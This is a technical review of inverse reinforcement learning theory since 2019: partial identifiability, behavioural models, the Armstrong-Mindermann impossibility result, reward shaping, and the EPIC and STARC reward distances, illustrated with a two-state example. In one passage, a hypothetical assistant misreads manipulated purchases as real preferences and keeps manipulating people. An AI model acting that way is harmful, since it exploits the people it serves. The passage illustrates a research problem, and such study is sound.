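# Inferring Rewards from Human Behaviour: Theory Since 2019 and Its Uptake in AI Alignment

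## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and the two questions open in 2019

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that aims to infer what an agent wants from what it does. It searches for the reward function behind the agent's behaviour, which is a rule that scores each step the agent takes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the task is to find behaviour that earns a high total. Revealed preference in economics is a closely related idea. Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers have used it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score by hand.

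How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on its use. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a good driver can accept a false account of the driver's motives if it improves the copying. Accuracy matters far more when the goal is to learn a person's real preferences and then have a capable system act on them, the use that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed for IRL in AI safety. Skalse and Abate (2024) wrote *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the fullest theoretical treatment of the subject, mainly with this second use in mind.

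### A world with two states

A simple example is a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "go". Staying leaves the agent where it is, and going moves it to the other state. The transition function describes these rules by giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action. In this world every such probability is 0 or 1. The reward function gives a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. Here staying in B earns 1 and every other step earns 0. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

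A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The best policy in this world is to go from A to B and then stay there. Starting in B, the agent earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which sums to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Starting in A, the agent takes one step to reach B and then earns the same rewards one step later, so the value of A is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The long-run value of an action, written Q\*, is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. In A, leaving is worth 9. Staying puts the agent back in A one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In B, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 8.1.

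### Three assumptions about the demonstrator

An IRL algorithm infers a reward from a policy or from samples of that policy. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the reward function of the demonstrator (the person or agent being observed) relates to the policy they follow. Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models.

The optimality model assumes that the demonstrator only ever takes actions with the highest long-run value. People make mistakes, so many algorithms use the Boltzmann-rational model instead, in which better actions are more likely and worse ones still happen:

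$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the action with the higher value. At zero they would pick at random, and as β grows their behaviour approaches optimal. Within a state, only differences in value affect the choice. In A, going is worth 0.9 more than staying, so at β = 1 the demonstrator goes with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.9), about 71%. In B, staying is worth 1.9 more than going, so they stay about 87% of the time.

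The maximal causal entropy model makes the randomness part of the demonstrator's goal. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL. At each step the demonstrator gains the ordinary reward plus α times the entropy of their policy in that state, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Skalse and Abate defend this as a model of limited rationality with an example about trains. One route is direct, and another is slightly faster but only if the traveller makes every connection. A traveller who knows they are fallible may take the direct train, because the faster route leaves no room for error.

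The same reward function produces a different policy under each model:

| State and action | Long-run value | Optimality model | Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | Maximal causal entropy, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, go | 9 | 100% | 71% | 67% |
| A, stay | 8.1 | 0% | 29% | 33% |
| B, stay | 10 | 100% | 87% | 84% |
| B, go | 8.1 | 0% | 13% | 16% |

The last two columns differ because a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as though all later choices will be optimal, whereas the entropy model also allows for randomness in those later choices.

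### What unlimited data can reveal

Even an observer who has watched long enough to know the demonstrator's policy exactly, and whose behavioural model is correct, generally cannot identify the reward function, because several reward functions produce the same policy. This is called partial identifiability, or ambiguity. In 2019 it was still an open question which properties of a reward function perfect data would determine under each behavioural model, and whether the remaining ambiguity matters.

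Russell observed in 1998 that inferring a reward from behaviour is an ill-posed problem, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in their later work on identifiability. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its first formal treatment. Assuming an optimal demonstrator and a reward that depends only on the state, they described the whole set of reward functions that fit a given policy. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue for every algorithm in the paper.

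The two-state world shows how large the set is. Let r_A and r_B be the rewards for spending a step in each state, whatever the action. A demonstrator who goes from A to B and then stays there is optimal exactly when being in B is worth at least as much as being in A. Being in B is worth 10r_B and being in A is worth r_A + 9r_B, so the condition reduces to r_B ≥ r_A. An observer learns only this inequality, which half of all possible pairs of numbers satisfy, including the pair in which both rewards are zero and the demonstrator has no reason to do anything.

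To choose one reward from the set, Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that favour the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Linear programming can find this reward efficiently. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin here comes from r_B = 1 and r_A = −1, but the demonstrator's behaviour is equally consistent with r_B = 1 and r_A = 0. The heuristic selects one reward without adding evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

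The extent of the ambiguity also depends on the behavioural model. An optimal demonstrator behaves identically under the original reward, which gives 1 for each step spent staying in B, and a second reward, which gives 1 for every step that ends in B, including the step of arriving. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 makes the better choice about 71% of the time in A and 87% in B under the original reward, but about 73% of the time in both states under the second. The demonstrator's mistakes therefore help an observer tell the two rewards apart, which optimal behaviour would not.

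### What a wrong model does to the answer

All of this assumed that the behavioural model was correct, which is never quite true for people. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and artificial intelligence. Some misspecification (a mismatch between the assumed model and how the demonstrator really acts) will therefore always remain. The other question open in 2019 was how much harm it does. IRL is workable if a mostly accurate model of behaviour yields a mostly accurate reward, and better psychology will then improve it further. But if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward, the difficulty may be insurmountable in practice.

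Worrying examples came before much of the theory. In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. The essay also includes a small simulation in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. The algorithm infers how much she values finishing, with the unpleasantness of the work fixed at −1. Steinhardt and Evans first assumed that Alice is optimal apart from random noise. After six days of delay, the algorithm assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did the work, its estimate jumped back to roughly its starting value, because the model could only explain her behaviour as very erratic.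 They then ran the inference with a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate and so put off things they value. That version never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Checking predictions is a weak safeguard against this kind of error. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A model with the right goal and a small mistake about the plan could easily score lower, and an algorithm that selects for predictive accuracy would then choose the model with the false motive.

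### Learning the biases and the reward together

If any fixed model of behaviour will be wrong, the model could instead be learned from the same data as the reward, but only with further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018 and contains the main impossibility result from before 2019.

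Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a function that takes in any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, bias and incompetence. It serves as a behavioural model, but one the observer does not know. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer must then split π into the right p and R, where a pair is compatible with the evidence if p(R) = π.

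Too many pairs of planner and reward are compatible with an observed policy. Suppose the policy is to go from A to B and stay there. A rational planner with a reward of 1 for staying in B produces it. So does an anti-rational planner, which always does as badly as possible by its own reward, with a reward of −1 for staying in B. So does an indifferent planner, which follows this policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The indifferent planner is the whole proof, since it ignores the reward and returns the policy. Observation alone therefore places no restriction on R. Watching the person in more environments need not help, since the policy already covers every situation and the rival pairs match it everywhere.

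An assistant that acts on such an inference can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm as regret, the true reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. They use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for agents with corrupted reward signals. If any reward function with values between −1 and 1 might be the true one, then for every policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. In the two-state world, total reward would then range from −10 to 10, so the largest possible regret is 20, and the assistant could lose at least 10 whatever policy it follows.

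It is not very surprising that every reward is possible if every planner is allowed, and Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". Machine learning usually gets around such theorems by preferring simple hypotheses, but the paper's more striking argument is that this preference does not help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Running a planner on a reward yields the policy, so a short addition turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into one for a degenerate pair, such as the indifferent planner with zero reward, or a planner that maximises immediate reward paired with a reward of 1 for doing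 whatever the policy does. The complexity of these pairs is therefore within a small constant of the minimum. Flipping two signs in any pair (p, R) also gives a pair (−p, −R) with the same behaviour, nearly the same complexity and the opposite values.

"Small" depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the intended pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages that, like ordinary ones, can express these constructions briefly. They also tried counting running time as well as program length, which makes no real difference. They tried penalising only the reward's complexity, which favours the zero reward, and only the planner's, which favours the grabbing planner.

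Another claim in the paper is a conjecture with a weaker case behind it: that the pair a sensible person would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones. The main support for it is that human biases are so detailed. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of the person would have to give the size of that effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a human policy is enormously complex as well, and a list of biases cannot settle whether some shorter program could generate it, because the shortest program for something may well contain details that its output does not reveal.

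The sign-flip result does not depend on such a conjecture. Even if the intended pair is the simplest, its mirror image is at most some constant c bits longer, so a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit favours the intended pair by a factor of at most 2^c. Further observations cannot widen that margin, because the two pairs predict exactly the same actions. It is less clear whether the argument carries over to the looser complexity penalties used in practice in machine learning. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's short account of the result, called the argument suggestive on that point, since the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity.

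### What the result rules out, and the ways around it

The theorem rules out recovering a person's reward from their behaviour with no added assumption except a preference for simplicity. It doesn't rule out predicting the person, which every compatible pair does perfectly, or IRL with a stated behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows someone a manipulative advertisement and then sees them buy the product. The purchase fits both a rational person who wanted the product and a person whose wishes the advertisement overrode. A system that settles on the first explanation will go on manipulating people, because the reward it has inferred doesn't count this as wrong.

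People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People disagree about how many of these an algorithm would need. One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that if a person picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, that is good reason to discard the anti-rational reading. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints remove the extreme pairs, but said that a great many other wrong pairs remain. He thought that adding constraints until only the right reward was left would in effect be writing that reward by hand. The commenter was not persuaded, and neither had a worked-out set of constraints to test.

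Shah's 2018 essay *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists assumptions that an observer could use to infer a reward from behaviour. The observer can fix the bias in advance, such as by assuming that people discount hyperbolically, or can assume only that people are roughly rational and learn the details from data. The observer can also use what people say, assuming that speech and action mostly agree and that regret is a sign that something went wrong. Uncertainty over many reward functions does not help by itself, because a system that had taken in all the evidence would still maximise the average of the remaining reward functions.

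The observer could also look inside the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand against Bob, who is betting as though his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that she will. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, yet they lead to the same action. The observer could tell the cases apart from her decision procedure, because in the first she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, while in the second she reads Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. But the observer would need to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob, and the parts of a human brain are not labelled.

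Each of these ways around the impossibility result reintroduces an assumption about how people behave, and any such assumption will be somewhat wrong. The result therefore makes the question about misspecification more pressing, because IRL needs a behavioural model and its prospects depend on how wrong that model can be before the inferred reward is useless. Theorists took up both questions from 2019 onwards, while most practical alignment work turned to language models trained on human feedback.

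## Theorems on which properties of a reward behaviour reveals

Even with perfect data and a correct behavioural model, more than one reward can fit the demonstrator's behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit lead to the same answer to the observer's question. For example, an assistant that only has to rank policies could use any of them if they all produce the same ranking. The theory therefore compares the changes to a reward that preserve the demonstrator's behaviour with the changes that preserve the ranking of policies.

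### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

Andrew Ng and colleagues described the best-known change, potential shaping, in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Then add to every step the discounted potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the two-state world, let the potential be 0 in A and 5 in B, with the discount factor γ at 0.9. Going from A to B then earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 0, and staying in B earns 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 instead of 1. Going from B to A earns −5, and staying in A still earns 0. The original and new rewards appear to describe different motives, since the new one gives a large bonus for entering B, a large penalty for leaving it and little for staying there.

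No choice changes, because the additions cancel along every path. Whatever potential the agent collects on entering a state, it pays back on the following step. For a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on,

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change where it started. In A, the long-run values stay at 9 for going and 8.1 for staying. In B, both drop by 5, from 10 to 5 for going and from 8.1 to 3.1 for staying. The gap between the two actions is still 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B. Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which all states have equal potential.

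Another harmless change redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same. It matters mainly when outcomes are random. Suppose that "go" takes the agent from A to B 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it in A. A reward of 1 for getting through and 0 for failing gives an expected reward of 0.8, and so does a reward of 0 for getting through and 4 for failing. The agent chooses whether to go but not whether it gets through, so only the expected reward affects its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) named this change S'-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state. The term also covers any change to the reward for a step that cannot happen, such as choosing to stay in A and ending up in B.

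Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless too, since it multiplies every policy's total by that number.

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The 2022 paper had left the question of whether other transformations preserve this order for future work. The result applies to a fixed transition function and discount factor, but it doesn't depend on the distribution of starting states.

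### Noisy demonstrators and the ranking of policies

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known reliability β reveals almost everything on that list. Skalse and colleagues proved that this demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution, and that the same is true under the maximal causal entropy model. Neither transformation changes the ranking of policies, so any reward that fits perfect data under the right model will rank every policy as the true reward does.

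In the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds of two actions equals β times the gap in their long-run values, so in the example, a demonstrator who goes from A 71% of the time at β = 1 values going 0.9 more than staying. This gives the observer every gap between actions in the same state, but not the values of the states themselves, which the observer has to guess. If the observer guesses 9 for A and 10 for B, working backwards gives the original reward. If they guess 9 for A and 5 for B, going from A must earn 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, staying in B must earn 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, and leaving B must earn 3.1 − 8.1 = −5. This is the shaped reward from above. Each guess corresponds to one choice of potentials. For any guess, the calculation fixes only the expected reward of each action, so S'-redistribution is still possible.

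The observer also learns the scale of the reward, which isn't needed to rank policies. If every reward doubled, the gaps would double too, and the demonstrator would then leave A 86% of the time. The observer can learn the scale only by knowing β, because a demonstrator with the original reward and twice the reliability would behave the same way.

The theorem concerns a complete policy, including what the demonstrator would do in states they never reach. An observer who sees only sampled behaviour learns slightly less. Noisy demonstrators sometimes take each available action, so they eventually visit every reachable state, and the only additional ambiguity is in the rewards for unreachable steps.

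These results are encouraging for inverse reinforcement learning, but the guarantee holds only if the behavioural model is exactly right and the observer uses the reward in the environment where they learned it. It fails under different dynamics or a different discount factor.

### Identifying the reward itself

Some uses require the reward itself, not just the ranking. For example, a scientist studying an animal's motives would like to know whether it values arriving somewhere or being there, but shaping obscures that distinction. In 2021, two groups studied when an observer could identify the reward more precisely.

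Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed the maximal causal entropy model and a reward that depends only on the state and the action. With rewards of that kind S'-redistribution does not arise. They proved that for any policy that takes every action sometimes, and for any numbers v(s) one likes to choose as the values of the states, exactly one reward function fits:

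$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here π is the observed policy, T gives the transition probabilities, and λ is the weight on entropy (α in the notation used earlier). Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, one too few per state, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. In the two-state world, the observer has only two independent probabilities from which to infer four rewards.

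Setting every v(s) to zero gives the member of the family in which the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of its probability. For the entropy-model demonstrator in the two-state world, with λ = 1, the rewards are about −0.41 for going from A to B, −1.09 for staying in A, −0.17 for staying in B and −1.86 for going from B to A. A demonstrator with these rewards has nothing to gain from looking ahead, yet behaves exactly like one who is trying to reach B. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly choose something like this interpretation, treating the demonstrator as short-sighted.

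Behaviour reflects both the immediate reward for an action and the value of the state it leads to. Cao and colleagues separate the two by observing the same preferences under two different discount factors or two different dynamics. If the settings differ enough, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if one could shape the reward with one set of potentials in the first setting and another set in the second, and end up with the same reward both times. In the two-state world, any two distinct discount factors rule this out, so observing the person at 0.9 and again at 0.5 would be enough. In theory, 0.9 and 0.89 would also be enough, but the equations are then nearly degenerate, and small errors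 in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues warn that a well-conditioned system is often a key requirement in practice. It is also unclear how one would observe the same person under two discount factors.

A deadline can also help identify a reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) also assumes the causal entropy model, but for a demonstrator who acts for a fixed number of steps in a world without chance. On the last step, the person's choice depends only on immediate rewards because there is no future to consider. One step earlier, they also weigh where the action will leave them. Comparing the two choices shows how much better off they are in one state than in another, which behaviour in an endless task does not reveal.

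Whether this works depends on the lengths of the loops the agent can follow through the environment. Kim and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each pair of state and action, and an arrow wherever one can follow another. They proved that if every point eventually leads to every other and the horizon is long enough, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A single place where the agent can stand still is enough, because it creates a loop of length 1. The two-state world has two such places. A ring in which every action moves the agent to the next position has none, and raising the rewards at one position while lowering them at the next has no effect on behaviour. Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse is after to build a maze in which the mouse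 can stay put.

Rewards may not be identifiable when the outcomes of actions depend on chance. In one of their examples, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The demonstrator can't make reaching that state more likely, so they act at random, just as they would if all states had the same reward. The paper left open when rewards are identifiable in worlds with chance. Cao and colleagues saw the result and extended it with a condition that covers such worlds if the observer knows what the final state is worth. The condition is that the available actions must lead to sufficiently varied patterns of time spent in each state. They also showed that the ambiguity returns if rewards can change from step to step.

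| Source | Demonstrator | Setting | What perfect data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Causal entropy | One environment, no deadline | The reward, except for one free number per state |
| Cao and colleagues | Causal entropy | Two sufficiently different environments or discount factors | The reward, up to a constant |
| Kim and colleagues | Causal entropy | No chance, known deadline, aperiodic graph | The reward, up to a constant |
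| Skalse and colleagues | Boltzmann-rational or causal entropy | One environment, no deadline, reward may depend on the next state | The reward, up to shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Skalse and colleagues | Optimal, showing every best action | As in the row above | The optimal policies |

These results are consistent once their assumptions are taken into account. The free number per state in Cao and colleagues' result is potential shaping, and allowing the reward to depend on the next state adds S'-redistribution. Economists have worked on identification for decades in dynamic discrete choice, which is much the same problem as IRL, and they have other ways to supply the missing numbers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a condition from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), under which the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in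 every state. This gives one equation for each missing number. In the two-state world, it would be enough to know that a person who always leaves gets zero reward in both states. The original reward satisfies this condition, but the shaped reward does not, since it gives 4.5 for leaving A and −5 for leaving B.

This knowledge may be easy to get for a firm that can decline to trade. For a person's preferences over their whole life, it isn't obvious which course of action is worth exactly zero in every situation, and behaviour cannot reveal it.

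### Optimal demonstrators and what they leave open

A demonstrator who never errs is less informative. Skalse and colleagues proved that optimal behaviour fixes the reward only up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. To build one, choose any numbers ψ(s) as the new values of the states. Then set the rewards so that each optimal action achieves exactly the value of its state, and every other action falls short by any amount:

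$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\big] \le \psi(s), \text{ with equality only for optimal actions}$$

With ψ at 10 in both states, the reward must be 10 − 9 = 1 for going from A and 1 for staying in B, while the rewards for the other two actions can be anything below 1. Setting those two to zero gives the arrival reward, which is the reward from the previous section of 1 for every step that ends in B. Its value gaps are 1 in both states, compared with 0.9 and 1.9 under the original reward, and no shaping or scaling turns one pair of gaps into the other.

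The two rewards have the same optimal policy but rank other policies differently. Suppose one agent starts in A and moves back and forth between the states forever, while another has only a 1% chance of leaving A at each step but then stays in B. The original reward gives the first agent 0 and the second about 0.83, whereas the arrival reward gives the first about 5.3 and the second about 0.92. An observer who has seen only the optimal policy cannot tell which of these two policies the demonstrator would consider worse.

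Skalse and Abate showed that in every environment except those with one state and two actions, some pair of rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. This difference doesn't matter for an assistant that finds a true optimum, but reinforcement learning in practice often stops short of one. Skalse and colleagues thought it prudent in such cases to preserve the whole ranking of policies.

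Even the guarantee about optimal policies holds only if the demonstrator shows every action that ties for best. If they break ties in their own way, the observed policy no longer determines which policies are optimal. For example, a person with no preferences might always happen to go to B and stay there, and an observer could not distinguish this person from someone who wants to be in B.

Sampled behaviour weakens the result further, because an optimal demonstrator may never visit some states. Suppose the demonstrator starts in B and stays. The observer never sees what the demonstrator would do in A, but can still rule out very high values for A, because the demonstrator would have left B to get there. A reward of 1.1 for each step spent staying in A is still possible. A would then be worth 11, and leaving B would be worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, just under the 10 for staying. An assistant that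 started in A therefore couldn't tell from the demonstrator's behaviour whether to move to B or stay in A.

### Why ordinary distance fails

The theorems so far treat two rewards as either equivalent or not. A theory of how serious the remaining ambiguity is requires a distance between rewards that is small when mistaking one for the other does little harm.

The most obvious measure of the difference between two reward functions, the straight-line (L2) distance between their lists of values, doesn't reflect how similarly they rank policies. In the two-state world, the original reward is about 6.7 from its shaped version, which ranks every policy identically, but only 2 from its own negative, which ranks them in the opposite order. Shrinking both the reward and its negative brings them arbitrarily close together without changing either ranking.

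Adam Gleave and colleagues offered a better measure, a distance called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form that removes any shaping, then calculates the correlation between the standard forms, which ignores scale and constant shifts. It doesn't require training a policy. EPIC gave a distance of zero between equivalent rewards that two simpler measures treated as different. The distance from a learned reward to the true one also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in environments not used to learn the reward. Gleave and colleagues also proved that EPIC bounds the regret of optimal policies.

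EPIC ignores which steps can occur, which weakens its guarantees. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 for an impossible step, staying in A and landing in B, and differ only in that one gives 1 and the other −1 for staying in B. If EPIC weights all steps equally, the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation, and the two rewards look almost identical although they favour opposite behaviour. *STARC* (2023), by Skalse and colleagues, shows more generally that EPIC's bound on regret grows with the size of the reward's numbers, so no single constant makes a small distance safe relative to what is at stake. It also shows that EPIC can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank every policy alike.

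*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) addresses a weakness of EPIC, which has to evaluate a learned reward on transitions far from its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. The paper proposes a distance that uses information about the environment's transitions. This distance can follow worst-case regret more closely than EPIC does, but the paper does not prove a regret bound for it.

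### How STARC distance works

STARC can be explained by counting how often a policy takes each possible step, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of each count times the reward for that step. Policies can change these counts only in certain ways. For example, an agent that enters B more often must also spend more time there or leave it more often. Some parts of the reward therefore add the same amount to every policy's total, and shaping and S'-redistribution alter only those parts. Removing them leaves a vector in the space of rewards. Its direction determines the ranking of policies, and its length is the reward's scale.

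STARC distance compares the directions in three steps. It canonicalises each reward by removing the inert part, normalises the result by dividing it by its length, and then compares the two normalised rewards. The standard version in Skalse and Abate canonicalises a reward by finding the shortest reward that shaping and S'-redistribution can produce from it, and takes half the straight-line distance between the normalised rewards. The distance ranges from 0, for rewards with the same ranking, to 1, for rewards with opposite rankings.

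The smallest interesting case has one state and three actions, so the agent simply picks an action over and over. Let the true reward be (1, 0, 0) for the three actions and the learned reward (1, 0.9, 0). With a single state, shaping can only add a constant, so canonicalising means subtracting the average:

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| As given | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.9, 0) |
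| Canonicalised | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | (0.37, 0.27, −0.63) |
| Normalised | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | (0.47, 0.34, −0.81) |

The normalised rewards are 0.92 apart, and half of that is 0.46. EPIC with equal weights on the actions also gives 0.46 here, because ignoring transitions makes no difference in a world with only one state.

The distance of 0.46 between two rewards with the same best action reflects what can go wrong when a policy falls short of that action. For example, a policy that picks the first action 90% of the time and the third action otherwise earns 0.9 per step under both rewards. Always picking the second action also earns 0.9 under the learned reward, so training on that reward gives no reason to avoid switching to it, even though the switch reduces the true reward from 0.9 to zero.

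The formal guarantee is about switches like this one. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected total under the true and the learned reward, and d for the distance between them. Skalse and Abate call a distance sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

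The left-hand side is the true reward lost in the switch, and the bracket is the range of true reward between the worst and best policies. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that some permitted switch loses at least L times the range times the distance. A large distance then guarantees that a serious mistake is possible. Skalse and Abate proved that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. They also proved that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC to within constant factors, so we should not expect to find a fundamentally better one.

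The constants depend on the environment, and the theorem shows only that they exist. In the three-action example, the worst switch loses 90% of the range at a distance of 0.46, so U must be at least about 1.95 there. It might be much larger in another environment, so a distance of 0.1 need not carry the same risk in both. Different versions of STARC can also rank two learned rewards differently by how close they are to the true one. Finally, the guarantee bounds the loss from the worst switch, which a real training run may never make.

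One can compute the distance without solving for the shortest reward. The first step is to shape the reward, using the value of each state under any fixed policy as the potential. The second is to replace each shaped reward by its average over the next states. In the three-action example, with a policy that chooses at random, this again means subtracting the average. Estimating the values of a fixed policy is a well-studied problem even in large environments, so this is the practical method.

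Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards to measure how ambiguous a policy is. Their measure is the diameter of the set of rewards that fit the policy, meaning the greatest distance between any two of them. For Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy demonstrators, the diameter is always zero. For optimal demonstrators, it depends on the policy. A demonstrator who treats all actions as equally good in every state must be indifferent between all policies, so the diameter is zero. The largest diameter across optimal policies is above zero in every environment except those with one state and two actions. The original reward and the arrival reward are about 0.30 apart by the standard STARC distance, so the set of rewards that fit "go to B and stay there" has a diameter of at least 0.30. Skalse and Abate did not calculate the largest diameter for optimal behaviour in general, but expected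 it to be quite large in typical cases.

### Demonstrators who do not discount exponentially

Every result above relies on a discount factor that stays the same at each step, whereas behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically.

The potential terms added by shaping then no longer cancel. If the reward at step t has weight d(t), the potential of the state reached at that step is multiplied by γd(t) in that step's reward and by −d(t + 1) in the next. These cancel only if each weight is γ times the one before, which is exponential discounting. A simple hyperbolic discounter might use the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, where the ratio between neighbours rises from 0.5 to 0.67 to 0.75 instead of staying constant.

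Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found that without shaping, the ambiguity in the reward takes another form and does more harm. In general, the behaviour of agents that discount non-exponentially does not contain enough information to identify even the correct optimal policy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Someone walks down a corridor with no choices in it to a room where they can take an early prize at once or wait one step for a late one. They weight rewards by 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at delays of zero, one and two steps. An observer who sees their noisy choices in the room works out that taking the early prize is worth 0.1 more to them than waiting. This would be true if the early prize were worth 0.6 and the late one 1, since 0.6 − 1/2 = 0.1, or if the early prize were worth 0.1 and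 the late one nothing. In the first case, the person would have planned to wait when they were in the corridor, one step earlier, because from there the early prize was worth 0.6/2 = 0.30 and the late one 1/3 ≈ 0.33. In the second case, they would have planned to take the early prize. With exponential discounting, the preference in the corridor would always match the preference in the room, so the observer could infer it without knowing which case was true.

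People who put things off often wish they had not, so an assistant would need to know whether someone is giving in to temptation or doing what they had always meant to do. Observing only what they do at that moment cannot settle this, but observing an earlier choice, such as whether they take a chance to commit in advance, might.

### Large spaces and finite data

The theorems above mostly assume finite sets of states and actions and an infinite time horizon. The restriction to finite sets seems the less serious of the two. Cao and colleagues expected most of their results to carry over to continuous spaces with essentially the same proofs and some technical care. For one classic continuous problem, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they found that observing behaviour under two different discount factors is always enough.

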